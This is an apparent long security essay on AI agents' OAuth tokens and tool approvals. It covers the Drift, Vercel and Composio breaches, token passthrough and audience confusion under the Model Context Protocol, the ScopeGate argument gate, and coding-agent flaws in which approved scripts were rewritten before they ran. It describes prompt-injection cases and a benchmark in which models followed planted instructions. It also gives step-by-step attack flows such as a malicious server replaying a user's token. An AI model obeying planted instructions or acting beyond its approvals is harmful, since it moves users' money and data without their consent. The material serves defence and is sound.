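Drift is an AI chat agent, owned by Salesloft, that companies put on their websites to answer visitors. Many companies connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records and support requests. An administrator logged in to Salesforce once to approve the connection, and Drift stored the resulting OAuth tokens. In August 2025 an attacker used stolen copies of these tokens to export data from the companies' Salesforce accounts. The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (2025) cites Google's threat intelligence group as saying that over 700 organizations were potentially affected.

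Each stolen token opened only the Salesforce account of the company that had approved it. A check that the tenants matched, which Microsoft's interface lacked, would therefore not have stopped this attack. Nobody checked whether the requests came from Drift or from someone who had stolen its tokens.

### How the attacker got the tokens

The Hacker News described the theft as a breach of Salesloft's sales platform. Later findings by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, place it elsewhere. Salesloft's *Trust Center* gives this sequence:

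1. From March to June 2025 the attacker had access to Salesloft's account at GitHub, a service for storing program code. The attacker downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows.
2. The attacker then entered the part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider, where Drift ran, and took the OAuth tokens for customers' integrations.
3. The attacker used those tokens to read customers' data.

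The tokens came from Drift's cloud environment, so the attacker did not need to trick customers or break into Salesforce. Mandiant found only limited reconnaissance in the main Salesloft application.

The attack's first step is still unexplained. CyberScoop, a security news site, noted in September 2025 that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into its GitHub account. Mandiant wrote in its closing summary that the attacker searched for secrets using GitHub personal access tokens, which let a program act for a GitHub user, but did not explain where those tokens came from.

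### From first use to revocation

Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, published Google's account on August 26. Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company whose data the attacker stole, later published a log timed to the second. Together with Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025) and Salesloft's notices, they give these dates:

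| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 8 | Earliest known use of the tokens on Salesforce accounts |
| August 9 | The attacker uses tokens for Drift Email, another integration, to read mail in a few Google Workspace accounts |
| August 12 | The attacker enters Cloudflare's Salesforce account |
| August 17 | The attacker exports Cloudflare's support cases |
| August 18 | Latest use that Google had identified |
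| August 20 | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all of Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce |
| August 23 | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |
| August 28 | Google announces that it has revoked the Drift Email tokens, and Salesforce disables the Drift connection |
| September 5 | Salesloft takes Drift offline |
| September 16 | Drift comes back online |

At Cloudflare, the attacker logged in on August 12 and spent two days listing the kinds of records, counting them, studying how support staff handled cases and looking up the limits on requests. There was then no activity for nearly 48 hours. On August 17 the attacker logged in from a new address at 11:11:23 UTC and began a bulk export half a minute later. The export took just over three minutes, and at 11:15:42 the attacker deleted the record of the job. Cloudflare reconstructed the events from other logs.

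The revocation on August 20 therefore came three days too late for Cloudflare. It is also unclear when anyone first noticed the attack. Salesforce says its own security teams detected unusual activity, while Salesloft, in a notice apparently from August 20, says it detected a security issue in Drift that day. *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Supply Chain Incident Response* (2025), by Rubrik, another customer, reports that Salesforce gave notice on August 22.

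Salesloft at first told customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce that they were safe. Google's discovery about the mail accounts showed that this was wrong, and on August 28 Larsen and colleagues advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as compromised. The Drift Email tokens had apparently remained valid for eight days after the first revocation.

Revoking the stolen tokens also did not disable credentials inside the stolen data. Customers who ask for technical help sometimes paste keys or passwords into a support request, and Larsen and colleagues judge that the attacker mainly wanted these. Cloudflare searched its stolen support cases and found 104 of its own API tokens, credentials that let programs use its services. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious use. On August 9, three days before entering Cloudflare's Salesforce account, the attacker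 tested a supposed Cloudflare token that proved invalid. Cloudflare suspects the token may have come from another Drift customer's data.

### Why Salesforce let the attacker in

The attacker sent Salesforce genuine bearer tokens, so its requests carried the same credential as Drift's. However, they came from different IP addresses. Google's list of the attacker's addresses includes rented servers and many exits from Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. All genuine Drift traffic came from a known set of addresses, which Salesloft gave to its partners so that they could search their logs for requests from anywhere else. The same list could have been used to block the attacker's requests, and Cloudflare now recommends restricting such connections by address.

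The attacker kept returning to Cloudflare's account for five days, far longer than a one-hour access token would allow. Either a stolen refresh token, which outlives the session, or a long session would explain this. Google advises customers to shorten their Salesforce session limits. Neither Google nor Cloudflare specifies which kind of token the attacker used.

Multi-factor login did not help either. The administrator may have confirmed the original login with a code from her phone, but OAuth is designed to let Drift work afterwards without her. Salesforce would have no reason to ask for another code when a token arrives, and a chat agent could not provide one.

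### Tokens that work only for their owner

The most direct fix is a sender-constrained token, which a service accepts only from a client that proves it holds a particular private key. OAuth has two standard ways to do this. The IETF published the newer one, Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), in 2023 as RFC 9449. If Drift and Salesforce had used it, the exchange would have worked as follows.

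1. Drift creates a private key, which it keeps, and a matching public key, which others can use to verify its signatures.
2. Drift asks Salesforce's authorization server for an access token and attaches a proof, a short signed message that includes the public key.
3. The server verifies the signature and ties the access token to a fingerprint of the public key, usually by writing the fingerprint into the token.
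4. With every request for data, Drift sends the token and a new proof. The proof states the type of request, the web address, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token.
5. Salesforce verifies the proof's signature and contents, and refuses the request unless the public key matches the fingerprint tied to the token.

A thief who has only the token fails at step 5, because they cannot sign with Drift's key and a proof signed with their own key has the wrong fingerprint.

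A thief who also intercepts a DPoP proof can use it for a short time, unless Salesforce records the identifiers of proofs it has already received. The proof doesn't cover the request body or the URL's query string. If a refund request carries its ticket number in the body, a proof the agent made for ticket 42 also works for a refund on ticket 99. DPoP establishes who sent the request, but other checks must catch the resource mismatch.

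The older standard, RFC 8705 from 2020, uses mutual TLS. TLS is the protocol that encrypts web connections, and normally only the server identifies itself with a certificate. With mutual TLS, the client does so as well:

1. Drift opens a connection to the authorization server, presents its certificate and signs part of the opening exchange with the matching private key.
2. The server issues an access token tied to a fingerprint of that certificate.
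3. Drift opens a connection to the data service in the same way and presents the token.
4. The data service refuses the token if the certificate on the connection has a different fingerprint.

There is no separate proof for a thief to intercept. But both companies have to manage certificates, and many services let a separate machine handle encryption before requests reach the application. That machine must then pass on the certificate details in a way that outsiders cannot forge.

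Refresh tokens complicate both schemes. DPoP ties a refresh token to the client's key only if the client cannot keep a secret, as with an app on a phone. A client that runs on a server, as Drift does, must instead identify itself to the authorization server whenever it uses a refresh token, often with a shared secret. An attacker who has both the refresh token and the secret can create a new key pair and obtain an access token tied to it, which will pass every later DPoP check. This may be relevant to Drift, because Mandiant found that the attacker had copied secrets from program settings, though its summary does not list which ones. RFC 8705 lets the client identify itself with its certificate instead of a shared secret, which prevents this attack as long as the private key stays secret.

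### Changing the refresh token at every use

Refresh-token rotation lets the authorization server detect a copied token. Each time a client uses a refresh token, the server returns a new one and retires the old one. Suppose Drift and a thief both hold refresh token R1. The thief uses it first and gets R2. When Drift next tries R1, the server detects that it has been retired, which means two parties have held it. The server cannot identify which one is legitimate, so it revokes R2 as well, and the administrator has to reconnect Drift. If Drift uses R1 first, the thief's attempt to use it triggers the same response.

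The thief has access until the second party tries the token. A busy chat agent might refresh every hour, which would have exposed a stolen refresh token on the first day. But if a company connected Drift and then stopped using it, Drift might never refresh, and the thief could keep access unnoticed. Rotation also doesn't stop a thief from using a stolen access token, which works until it expires or someone revokes it.

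A legitimate client can also set off the alarm. If the server sends R2 but the reply gets lost, Drift will send R1 again, just as a thief might. To avoid false alarms, some servers accept the old token for a grace period of a few seconds or minutes, but a thief can use it during that time too.

Whether each method would have stopped the attacker depends on what the attacker copied. In this table, the DPoP client identifies itself with a shared secret, and the mutual TLS client with its certificate.

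| What the attacker copied | DPoP | Mutual TLS | Rotation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access token | Refused | Refused | Works until it expires |
| Refresh token and client secret | Works, with a new key | Refused | Works until Drift also tries the token |
| All of these and the private key | Works | Works | Works until Drift also tries the token |

### An attacker inside the agent's host

The last row may be the most realistic for Drift. The attacker was in the environment where Drift ran, and Drift would have needed its private key there to make requests. If the key had been in a file or database next to the tokens, the attacker could have copied both and used them from a rented server.

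Drift could have kept the key in separate hardware that signs messages but never releases the key. The attacker could still have used the hardware to sign messages, as Drift's own software would, but only while they had access to Drift's systems. They could not have taken the tokens away and used them from Tor. Removing the attacker from Drift's systems would have ended the attack on every customer, except through proofs signed in advance. DPoP lets a service make those proofs fail by requiring each proof to include a fresh value that the service chooses.

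An attacker who can steer the model with a planted message doesn't need to break into the host, because the agent's own software will sign the request. Proving who sent a request also doesn't stop an honest agent from obtaining a new token and repeating a payment.

### The Vercel breach: a grant from a company that was not a customer

In 2026 attackers again took tokens from companies that connect AI agents to other services. One such company, Context AI, had released an office suite whose agents could act in a user's other applications. Vercel, which hosts websites, was not a customer, but according to Context AI's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions.

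In March, Context AI discovered an intruder in its AWS environment. It hired investigators, informed one customer and shut the environment down. In April it learned, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably taken users' OAuth tokens before the shutdown and had apparently used one to enter Vercel's Google Workspace. According to Vercel (2026), the attacker then took over a Vercel employee's Google Workspace account, used it to get into her Vercel account, and eventually read settings that customers had stored with Vercel and not marked as sensitive. Such settings can include API keys and database passwords.

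Shutting down Context AI's servers could not invalidate a copied token, because Google decides whether to accept it. The employee or Vercel's Workspace administrators could have removed the app's access at any time, but neither had any reason to suspect it. Vercel later published the app's identifier so that other organizations could check for it. Vercel's customers could not revoke the employee's grant and had to replace their exposed keys. Vercel warned them that deleting their projects or accounts would not be enough, since the keys might still give access to other systems.

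### The Composio breach: tokens that nobody in the middle could revoke

Composio supplies ready-made connections between AI agents and other applications, so it stores tokens for many users. In May 2026 an attacker got into an internal AI tool that monitored these connections for failures. From there the attacker reached the systems that repair connections automatically, then ran code in the environment that executes agents' tool calls. Sender-constrained tokens help least against this kind of attacker. Composio (2026) reports that 5,001 GitHub connections, 12 Gmail connections and a few for other applications were leaked, in total about 0.3% of its active connections.

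The attacker also had Gmail tokens belonging to Composio employees. Some of Composio's secondary systems let people log in through an emailed link, so anyone who could read an employee's mail could log in to those systems as that employee. A mail token's scope covers only mail, but its holder can in effect log in to every service that sends login links to that mailbox.

Composio revoked tokens for about 100 applications, including every connection that it knew had leaked. It puts the share of connections it could not revoke at under 5%. These included most API keys, which users had created at other services and pasted into Composio, so the users had to cancel those themselves. They also included some OAuth tokens. For example, Google refused to revoke some tokens if a Workspace administrator had approved the app for the whole organization, or if someone had already deleted the app's registration.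 Those tokens still worked. In the first case, the administrator could remove the app. In the second, deleting the registration had blocked the normal way to revoke the tokens, even though it looks like a safe response to a breach.

Composio warned users of a similar problem in its own product, where deleting a connection did not necessarily cancel the token at the other service. To be sure the token was cancelled, users had to call a separate revocation function.

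| Credential | Who could end its access | Who could not |
|---|---|---|
| Drift's OAuth tokens for Salesforce | Salesloft and Salesforce, for all customers at once | People whose details were in the stolen records |
| API keys stored in Drift | The customer, at the service that issued the key | Salesloft |
| Context AI's token for Google Workspace | The employee, Vercel's administrators or Google | Vercel's customers |
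| Most OAuth tokens stored in Composio | Composio, through the other service | |
| OAuth tokens that Google would not revoke for Composio | The Workspace administrator, if one had approved the app | Composio |
| Most API keys stored in Composio | The user, at the service that issued the key | Composio |

Companies that build on Composio were exposed indirectly. Hyperagent's *Composio Security Incident* (2026) reports that Hyperagent learned late on May 21 that the breach had affected some of its customers' GitHub tokens. Hatz AI's *Composio Tool Deprecation* reports that Composio first indicated that Hatz was unaffected, then on May 23 advised it to reset all connected accounts. Hatz disabled its Composio integrations and revoked keys "where possible".

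Composio also restricted customers' existing API keys to the internet addresses they had used in the two weeks before the breach. This would have stopped an attacker who used a stolen key from elsewhere, but it blocked legitimate customers whose address had changed or who used a VPN, which routes traffic through another address.

The service that accepts the tokens can act fastest, but it tends to block too broadly. On August 28, 2025, Salesforce disabled every Salesloft integration, including those in which Salesloft had found no malicious activity, and restored all but Drift on September 7. In June 2026, Salesforce staff noticed unusual activity in Klue Battlecards, an app that gives sales teams information about competitors. Salesforce then blocked every organization from connecting through the app until further notice, according to its *Security Advisory* (2026). The Next Web's *LastPass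 says hackers stole customer data through a supply chain breach* (2026) attributes the Klue breach to stolen OAuth tokens as well.

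## The Model Context Protocol: the wrong server and the wrong object

In the Drift, Context AI and Composio breaches, attackers broke into companies that stored tokens. An attacker who runs a service that agents connect to can get tokens without breaking in, because the agents send them to the service. The Model Context Protocol makes such connections easy to add. An MCP client, the part of an AI application that makes the requests, can connect to an MCP server it has never used before and offer that server's tools to the model. One agent may use a dozen servers run by different organizations.

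### A token for one server, presented to another

Suppose the online shop runs a ticket server at `https://tickets.example.com`, and a contractor runs a translation server at `https://translate.example.com`. Both accept tokens from the shop's authorization server. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) warns of the following kind of attack.

1. The support agent contacts the translation server, which replies that it needs a token and lists the scopes it wants.
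2. The user logs in at the authorization server and agrees. The authorization server issues a token that records the user, the scopes and an expiry of 11:00.
3. The agent sends a customer's message to the translation server with the token attached.
4. The translation server, which is malicious or under an attacker's control, sends the same token to the ticket server and asks for a refund on ticket 42.
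5. The ticket server finds a valid signature from an authorization server it trusts, a real user and an expiry in the future. It makes the refund.

The scope might prevent this, since a translation server doesn't need permission to issue refunds. But the translation server chooses which scopes to list, and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires clients to treat that list as authoritative for the request. An attacker who runs the server can therefore include the refund scope and hope that the user doesn't read the consent screen closely. If the attacker only wants to read tickets, a general scope such as "read" may be enough.

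### Token passthrough

A server that isn't malicious can also send a token to the wrong place. The ticket server needs the payment service to move the money, and the payment service requires a token too. The programmer's easiest solution is to forward the one the agent sent. MCP's documentation calls this token passthrough and forbids it.

Each party then relies on a check that nobody makes:

| Party | What it assumes | What is true |
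|---|---|---|
| Agent | Only the ticket server receives the token | The payment service receives it as well |
| Ticket server | The payment service will decide whether the token is good | The payment service may not know whom the token was issued for |
| Payment service | The ticket server sent the request and has validated the token | Anyone with the token could have sent it, and the ticket server only forwarded it |

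Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025) describes the payment service's two mistakes, and its *Security Best Practices* describes some of the consequences. An agent that can use its token directly at the payment service can bypass the ticket server's limits on how many requests it may make. The payment service's logs may show the wrong program as the source of the request, which makes an incident harder to investigate. A thief with a stolen token can extract data through the ticket server.

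To fix this, the ticket server obtains a separate token for the payment service, as a client of that service. The agent's token then never leaves the ticket server. However, the ticket server now uses its own authority on the user's behalf, as Hardy's compiler did, so it still has to check that this user may make this refund before it uses that token.

### The resource parameter and the audience

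To stop a token from working at the wrong server, the authorization server has to know which server the token is for. RFC 8707, an OAuth extension, provides a field for this, called `resource`. With the translation server, the exchange works like this:

1. The client adds `resource=https%3A%2F%2Ftranslate.example.com` to the request that opens the login page. (The odd characters encode the colon and slashes.) It sends the same value again when it exchanges the authorization code for a token.
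2. The authorization server writes `https://translate.example.com` into the token's audience field, `aud`, and signs the token.
3. The translation server compares `aud` with its own address, finds a match and accepts the token.
4. If the translation server presents the token to the ticket server, the ticket server compares `aud` with `https://tickets.example.com`, finds a mismatch and refuses.

The translation server can't change the audience without invalidating the signature. If the payment service also checks the audience, passthrough fails too, because the token was issued for the ticket server.

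### When the authorization server ignores the parameter

Zuplo, which sells API management software, points out that OAuth requires authorization servers to ignore request parameters they don't recognize. A server that doesn't implement RFC 8707 can therefore ignore the `resource` parameter and still issue a token. IETF's *Resource Token Response Parameter* (2026), a draft specification, notes that such a token might not be restricted to any resource, and that RFC 8707 gives the authorization server no way to confirm which resource it accepted. The client therefore has no standard way to find out whether it received the restricted token it asked for.

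According to a table by Zuplo, checked on July 24, 2026, the widely used products Microsoft Entra ID, Amazon Cognito and Keycloak do not support resource indicators. Entra ID and Keycloak can set an audience through the scope parameter instead, but a general-purpose MCP client would have to identify the product to use this method.

Auth0, another identity provider, uses the `resource` value to set the audience only after a customer enables a compatibility profile. If the client also sends Auth0's own `audience` parameter, `audience` takes precedence. Without the profile, according to Auth0's support pages, the service falls back to a different audience, which it doesn't allow for clients that registered themselves automatically, so their logins fail. A failed login is inconvenient, but it is safer than silently issuing an unrestricted token.

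A server that checks the audience strictly will refuse legitimate users if their tokens contain an unexpected value. Some users of an MCP gateway logged in successfully and then got an audience error because their identity providers, such as ServiceNow and Authentik, put an identifier like the client's ID in the audience field. In April 2026 the project merged *fix(oauth): auto-learn IdP audience and persist as resource for token validation* (madhav165, 2026), which makes the gateway learn the provider's value and accept it from then on. RFC 8707 allows an authorization server to translate the requested address into another value. But if that value is a client ID, and the agent uses the same ID at the ticket and translation servers, tokens for both have the same audience and the audience check can't distinguish them.

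| Audience in the translation server's token | What the ticket server does | Result of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| The translation server's address | Compares it with its own address | Refused |
| The translation server's address | Skips the check | Succeeds |
| None | Requires its own address | Refused, but honest tokens without an audience fail too |
| None | Accepts tokens without an audience | Succeeds |
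| The client's ID, the same for both servers | Accepts that ID | Succeeds |

An operator under pressure to make logins work may well move from the third row to the fourth. The sender-constrained tokens described in connection with Drift would be a second defense, because the translation server doesn't have the agent's private key. But under MCP's core rules, clients send ordinary bearer tokens.

### What each revision required

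Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, initially without authentication requirements for remote servers. Four later revisions changed this.

| Revision | Client names the server in `resource` | Server checks the audience | Forwarding the client's token | Automatic registration of unknown clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 26, 2025 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Recommended |
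| June 18, 2025 | Required | Required | Forbidden | Recommended |
| November 25, 2025 | Required | Required | Forbidden | Optional, for compatibility |
| July 28, 2026 | Required | Required | Forbidden | Deprecated |

The March revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), adopted OAuth 2.1 and required servers to validate tokens under OAuth's general rules. It also described how a server could log users in through a third party, keeping the third party's token and giving the client a different one. This avoids passthrough in one direction, but the revision did not prohibit passthrough in general.

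The Model Context Protocol's June revision introduced the audience rules. One sentence required authorization servers to accept only tokens valid for their own resources, but MCP servers are the ones that accept tokens. The November revision corrected "authorization servers" to "MCP servers". It also required clients to refuse to proceed unless the authorization server supports PKCE, a method that ties an authorization code to the client that began the login.

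The July 2026 revision did not change the audience rules but addressed a related attack on the client. An attacker who runs one authorization server may trick a client into sending that server a code issued by an honest one. Clients must now record which authorization server they expect a reply from and, if the reply includes an issuer, compare the two. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) also forbids clients to reuse credentials from one authorization server at another.

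Another July change requires the client to resend a request with a new request ID if the connection breaks before a reply arrives. If the first call had already made a refund, the ticket server can't use the request ID to recognize the second call as a duplicate.

These requirements have had two gaps since June 2025. Authorization is optional, so a server can comply with the protocol without requiring a token. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also still describes audience binding as available "when the Authorization Server supports the capability". The client must send the parameter either way. The MCP server must reject tokens that weren't issued for it, but it can't ensure that an authorization server run by someone else supplies the information needed to check this.

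### One consent, used by another client

MCP's documentation describes a confused-deputy case in which every token goes to the right server. In this case, an MCP server acts as a proxy between many clients and a third-party service, such as a file store. The proxy uses the same client ID, `mcp-proxy`, with the file store, whichever MCP client is behind the request.

1. A user connects her usual agent through the proxy. The file store's authorization server asks whether `mcp-proxy` may have access. She agrees, and it stores a cookie in her browser to remember this.
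2. An attacker registers a new client with the proxy, which accepts registrations from anyone, and gives `attacker.com` as the return address.
3. The attacker sends the user a link that starts a login for the new client.
4. She clicks it. Her browser sends the cookie, and the authorization server skips the consent screen because she has already approved `mcp-proxy`.
5. The proxy receives a code from the file store's authorization server and exchanges it for a token. It then creates its own code for the new client and sends it to `attacker.com`.
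6. The attacker exchanges that code for a token to the proxy and reads the user's files.

The user did consent, but for her own agent. In the refund example's terms, the missing check is on who may act. Audience binding doesn't help because the attacker's token is correctly issued for the proxy. PKCE doesn't help either, because the attacker's client started the login and can prove it.

To fix this, the proxy must keep a list of the clients each user has approved and ask the user about any new client before it contacts the file store. The approval screen must show the client's name, the scopes and the return address. The proxy must store the value it uses to recognize the reply only after the user approves. Otherwise, an attacker could craft a link that skips the approval screen.

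The user then has to recognize a malicious client by its name and address. Automatic registration makes this hard. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) objects that it creates large numbers of anonymous clients with no link to an accountable developer or organization. MCP now prefers Client ID Metadata Documents, in which the client's ID is a web address where its developer publishes the client's name and permitted return addresses. This connects the client to a domain, unless the client runs on the user's own computer and receives replies there. In that case, another program on the computer can claim the genuine client's web address as its own ID, and the user will see the genuine client's name.

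### How many servers comply

No published measurement shows how many MCP servers check the audience. Dissanayaka calls confusion between audiences the most common exploit in production, but doesn't give a count. The closest study is Zhou, Zhang and colleagues' *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026). They used search engines for internet-connected devices to find candidates, sent each an MCP greeting and confirmed 7,973 live servers.

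Of these, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools without any authentication, 2,312 used a fixed token or API key, and 2,428 used OAuth. Most of the unauthenticated servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations, so the lack of authentication is probably less serious than it sounds. But one was a company's internal customer database, from which anyone could retrieve more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

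They then tested 119 OAuth servers using VS Code's Copilot as the client and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. About 97% of the servers had flaws in how they registered clients, such as accepting any return address from an anonymous caller, which is step 2 of the proxy attack. 81 of the 119 also obtained tokens for another service, as the proxy does.

Zhou and colleagues chose these 119 servers because they allow automatic registration and so could be tested without arranging each login by hand. The 97% therefore doesn't apply to OAuth servers in general. They also excluded 316 servers behind strict company access controls, which may be better run. They looked for nine types of flaw, but a missing audience check was not among them. To test for one, they would have had to present a token issued for one server to another that trusts the same authorization server. Given the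 high rate of other flaws, there is little reason to assume that servers check the audience correctly.

### The right server and the wrong ticket

A correct token audience doesn't stop a refund approved for ticket 42 from going to ticket 99, because both tickets are on the same server. The model writes the ticket number in the call's arguments, and a sentence planted in a customer's message can change that number.

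MCP lets a server decide which scopes a call needs based on its arguments. The ticket server could define a scope for each ticket and refuse the call on ticket 99 until the user grants that scope, but it would have to ask her again for every ticket. When a client requests a new scope, the July revision tells it to request all its earlier scopes again so that it doesn't lose them. After an afternoon's work, the agent's token might cover every ticket it has handled, and the model would again be choosing among them.

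The July revision also increased the number of identifiers passed as arguments, because it removed sessions, which let a server keep track of a client between calls. A server that needs to store something between calls, such as a half-finished order, now gives the client a handle, and the client sends it back as an ordinary tool argument. The server should check that the handle belongs to the user named in the token, because otherwise anyone who has the handle can use it, as with a bearer token.

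### An audit of three agent frameworks

The software around the model could also compare the arguments with what the user approved. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (June 2026), Mellafe Zuvic, an independent researcher in Chile, examined whether three popular packages do this by default. LangChain, with its companion LangGraph, and LlamaIndex are libraries for building agents. The third package, the Stripe Agent Toolkit, lets agents use the payment company Stripe. Mellafe Zuvic read specific versions of their public code to see whether anything checks each call's argument values against a policy before the tool runs, and refuses the call by default.

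None of them did:

- LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool by the name the model supplied, usually check that the arguments have the right types, and run it. A developer can add human approval, but it is not on by default.
- LlamaIndex checks that the named tool exists and passes it the model's arguments. It asks a person only if the tool's author wrote that step.
- The Stripe toolkit limits which kinds of action an agent can take, and Stripe's restricted keys limit what the key permits. Within those limits, the toolkit forwards the model's choice of amount, customer and payment.

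Mellafe Zuvic calls the existing controls "capability gating", meaning that they determine which tools the model can see. Capabilities in Dennis and Van Horn's sense would also name the object. A type check can reject a ticket number that contains letters, but it accepts both 42 and 99, so it can't catch a call that names the wrong ticket.

To show the effect, he gave LangChain a fixed model output containing a call to change a merchant's payout account to `acct_ATTACKER_999`. LangChain ran the call, and the simulated payment system recorded the new account.

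The frameworks' developers could fairly reply that a general library can't determine which payout account belongs to the merchant. Mellafe Zuvic acknowledges that the frameworks are designed to leave this to whoever builds the agent, and he doesn't claim to have found a vulnerability in any of the products. He objects to the default. The agent's developer has to write the policy, but the library could block any tool that moves money until the developer has supplied one.

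### ScopeGate's five stages

His proposed control, ScopeGate, is a tool gateway that uses fixed rules and no language model. It receives the tool name and arguments and applies five stages in order. For the refund on ticket 42, they would work as follows:

1. Scope: the policy must list the refund tool. The gate refuses any tool it doesn't list, including misspelled names.
2. Authorization: each restricted argument must have a value on its list. If the list of tickets contains only 42, the call on ticket 99 fails here.
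3. Money ceiling: the amount must be a finite number between zero and a maximum, here $500.
4. Idempotency: trusted software outside the model must have supplied an idempotency key.
5. Default deny: the gate allows the call only if it passed every stage, and treats any error as a refusal.

The policy must come from the agent's operator and must not depend on anything a model wrote. Otherwise the planted sentence that changed the ticket number in the call could also add ticket 99 to the list.

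The second stage catches the resource mismatch, but the published algorithm is weaker against the other failures. It checks each argument separately and has one ceiling per tool. If the user approved $500 on ticket 42 and $20 on ticket 99, the list contains both tickets, and a $500 refund on ticket 99 passes. The fourth stage checks only that a key is present, so a second refund with a new key passes too. The gate also keeps no running total, so ten $500 refunds pass the ceiling check.

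Mellafe Zuvic requires the policy to stay unchanged for the whole conversation so that an attacker can't alter it partway through. Taken literally, this also prevents the user who withdraws her approval at 10:05 from removing ticket 42 from the list until the conversation ends. The rule suits a merchant's payout account, which rarely changes, much better than a set of approved tickets.

### What the tests found

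ScopeGate refused the payout change that LangChain had run, because the policy allowed only the merchant's own account. Mellafe Zuvic then tested it in several ways, always with simulated payments:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 48 prepared attempts to get past the gate, such as lookalike letters and malformed amounts | None allowed |
| 40 attempts by an attacking model that saw the reasons for each refusal | All 29 unauthorized calls refused; 9 malformed; 2 harmless calls allowed |
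| 10 trials in which Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, tried to change a payout account | All 10 refused |
| 10 legitimate calls by two other models | None refused |

The prepared attempts had exposed a mistake in an earlier version of ScopeGate, which accepted the special value NaN ("not a number") as an amount. Computers treat every comparison with NaN as false, so the check for amounts above the ceiling did not catch it. The current version requires the amount to be within the range, so NaN fails.

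The refusals are otherwise unsurprising, because a program that checks accounts against a list will reject any account that isn't on it, however the model came to choose it. The tests suggest that the program does this correctly, but they don't show that an operator can write a complete list for a real business. Ten legitimate calls are also too few to establish how often the gate would wrongly refuse one. Even if they were a random sample, a gate that wrongly refused a quarter of legitimate calls would allow all ten about one time in eighteen.

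A separate benchmark by Mellafe Zuvic suggests why developers shouldn't rely on the model instead. He gave 27 models planted instructions that made an unauthorized action look like part of the user's task. Twelve cheaper models attempted the action in 60% of trials on average, and fifteen flagship models in 19%. Rates for individual models ranged from 0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 100% for GPT-4o mini. He wrote the scenarios himself, and the rates may differ in longer tasks because each scenario was a single exchange.

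ScopeGate controls only the calls that pass through it. In the tests, ScopeGate ran inside the agent's application, so it would not intercept a request from a thief who had copied the agent's token and contacted the ticket server directly. To refuse that request, the ticket server would need its own record of which refunds the user had approved.

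## Seventeen flaws in which an agent's approval did not cover what it did

ScopeGate compares each call with a list that an operator wrote in advance. Coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a developer's computer, more often show the developer a command and run it once she clicks "approve". The agent's software must then ensure that what runs is what she approved. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published security advisories for flaws in which the software failed to do this. The vendors have fixed all of these flaws. Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands on several of its operator's machines. Two concern the code editor Cursor, and two concern Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

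He set the selection rules before reading the advisories. Each advisory had to name a fixed version, a lasting effect, and an approval, standing permission or operator's policy that did not cover that effect. He left out forged approvals, mistakes in parsing commands, actions that ran with no approval at all, and four advisories he considered open to dispute. The 17 flaws don't show how often agents exceed their approvals, and OpenClaw's large share may partly reflect how many advisories its maintainers publish.

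In five of the seventeen flaws, the approval covered the action when the user gave it, but something it depended on changed before the action ran. In the other twelve, nothing changed in between, and the software did more than the approval allowed.

### A script rewritten after approval

The OpenClaw flaw that Santos-Grueiro calls 8g75, after the first block of its advisory number, belongs to the group of five. It worked like this:

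1. A caller asks for permission to run `sh ./script.sh`, which executes whatever the file `script.sh` contains.
2. The user approves.
3. The caller rewrites `script.sh`.
4. OpenClaw compares the command with the approved one, finds the same text and runs the new contents.

OpenClaw did not check whether a script's contents had changed after approval. According to GitLab's *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026), OpenClaw's maintainers wrote a first fix on March 7, 2026, for shell scripts and a few other kinds. A day later they found that it missed scripts run by Bun and Deno, two programs that execute JavaScript. On March 9 they shipped a fix that the advisory describes as complete. OpenClaw now takes a snapshot of the script at approval and refuses to run a file that no longer matches. But on March 13, GitLab's *GHSA-qc36-x95h-7j53* (2026) described the same attack through two more script runners,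 tsx and jiti, and fixing it required another release.

This repair must be extended for each new script runner, much like the list of protected files that Hardy rejected for his compiler. OpenClaw could avoid the problem by refusing every approved command whose files it cannot identify, but it would then refuse many harmless commands.

| Advisory | What the user approved | What changed before it ran | What the fix checks |
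|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw 8g75 | A command that runs a script | The script's contents | The script matches the snapshot |
| OpenClaw q399 | A command, by name | The search path, so the name led to another program | The name still leads to the approved program |
| OpenClaw mwcg | A working directory | The target of a link that stood for the directory | The directory is not a link |
| OpenClaw wj55 | An action waiting in a queue | The operator's policy, which became stricter | The current policy allows the action |
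| Cursor 24mc | An entry for an MCP server | The command in the entry | The user has approved the changed entry |

In *CVE-2025-54136*, Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) describe a flaw they found in Cursor. A Cursor project can contain a file that lists MCP servers and the command that starts each one. Cursor prompted the developer to approve each entry once, then stored only the entry's name. An attacker who could edit a shared project could add an entry with a harmless command, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace the command. The new command ran without a prompt every time the colleague opened the project. Cursor released a fix on July 29, 2025, 13 days after the report. Any edit to an entry, even an added space, now triggers a new prompt. This closes the gap, but a developer who has to confirm every trivial edit may stop reading the prompts.

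The queue flaw, wj55, most resembles the refund that goes through after the user has withdrawn her approval. OpenClaw's gateway accepted an action under one policy and delivered it after the operator had tightened that policy. According to the security company Corgea, the gateway now checks the action against the current policy when delivering it. Santos-Grueiro points out that the receiving machine carries out the action after delivery, so there is still a shorter period in which the policy can change before the action runs.

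### A command approved for one machine and run on another

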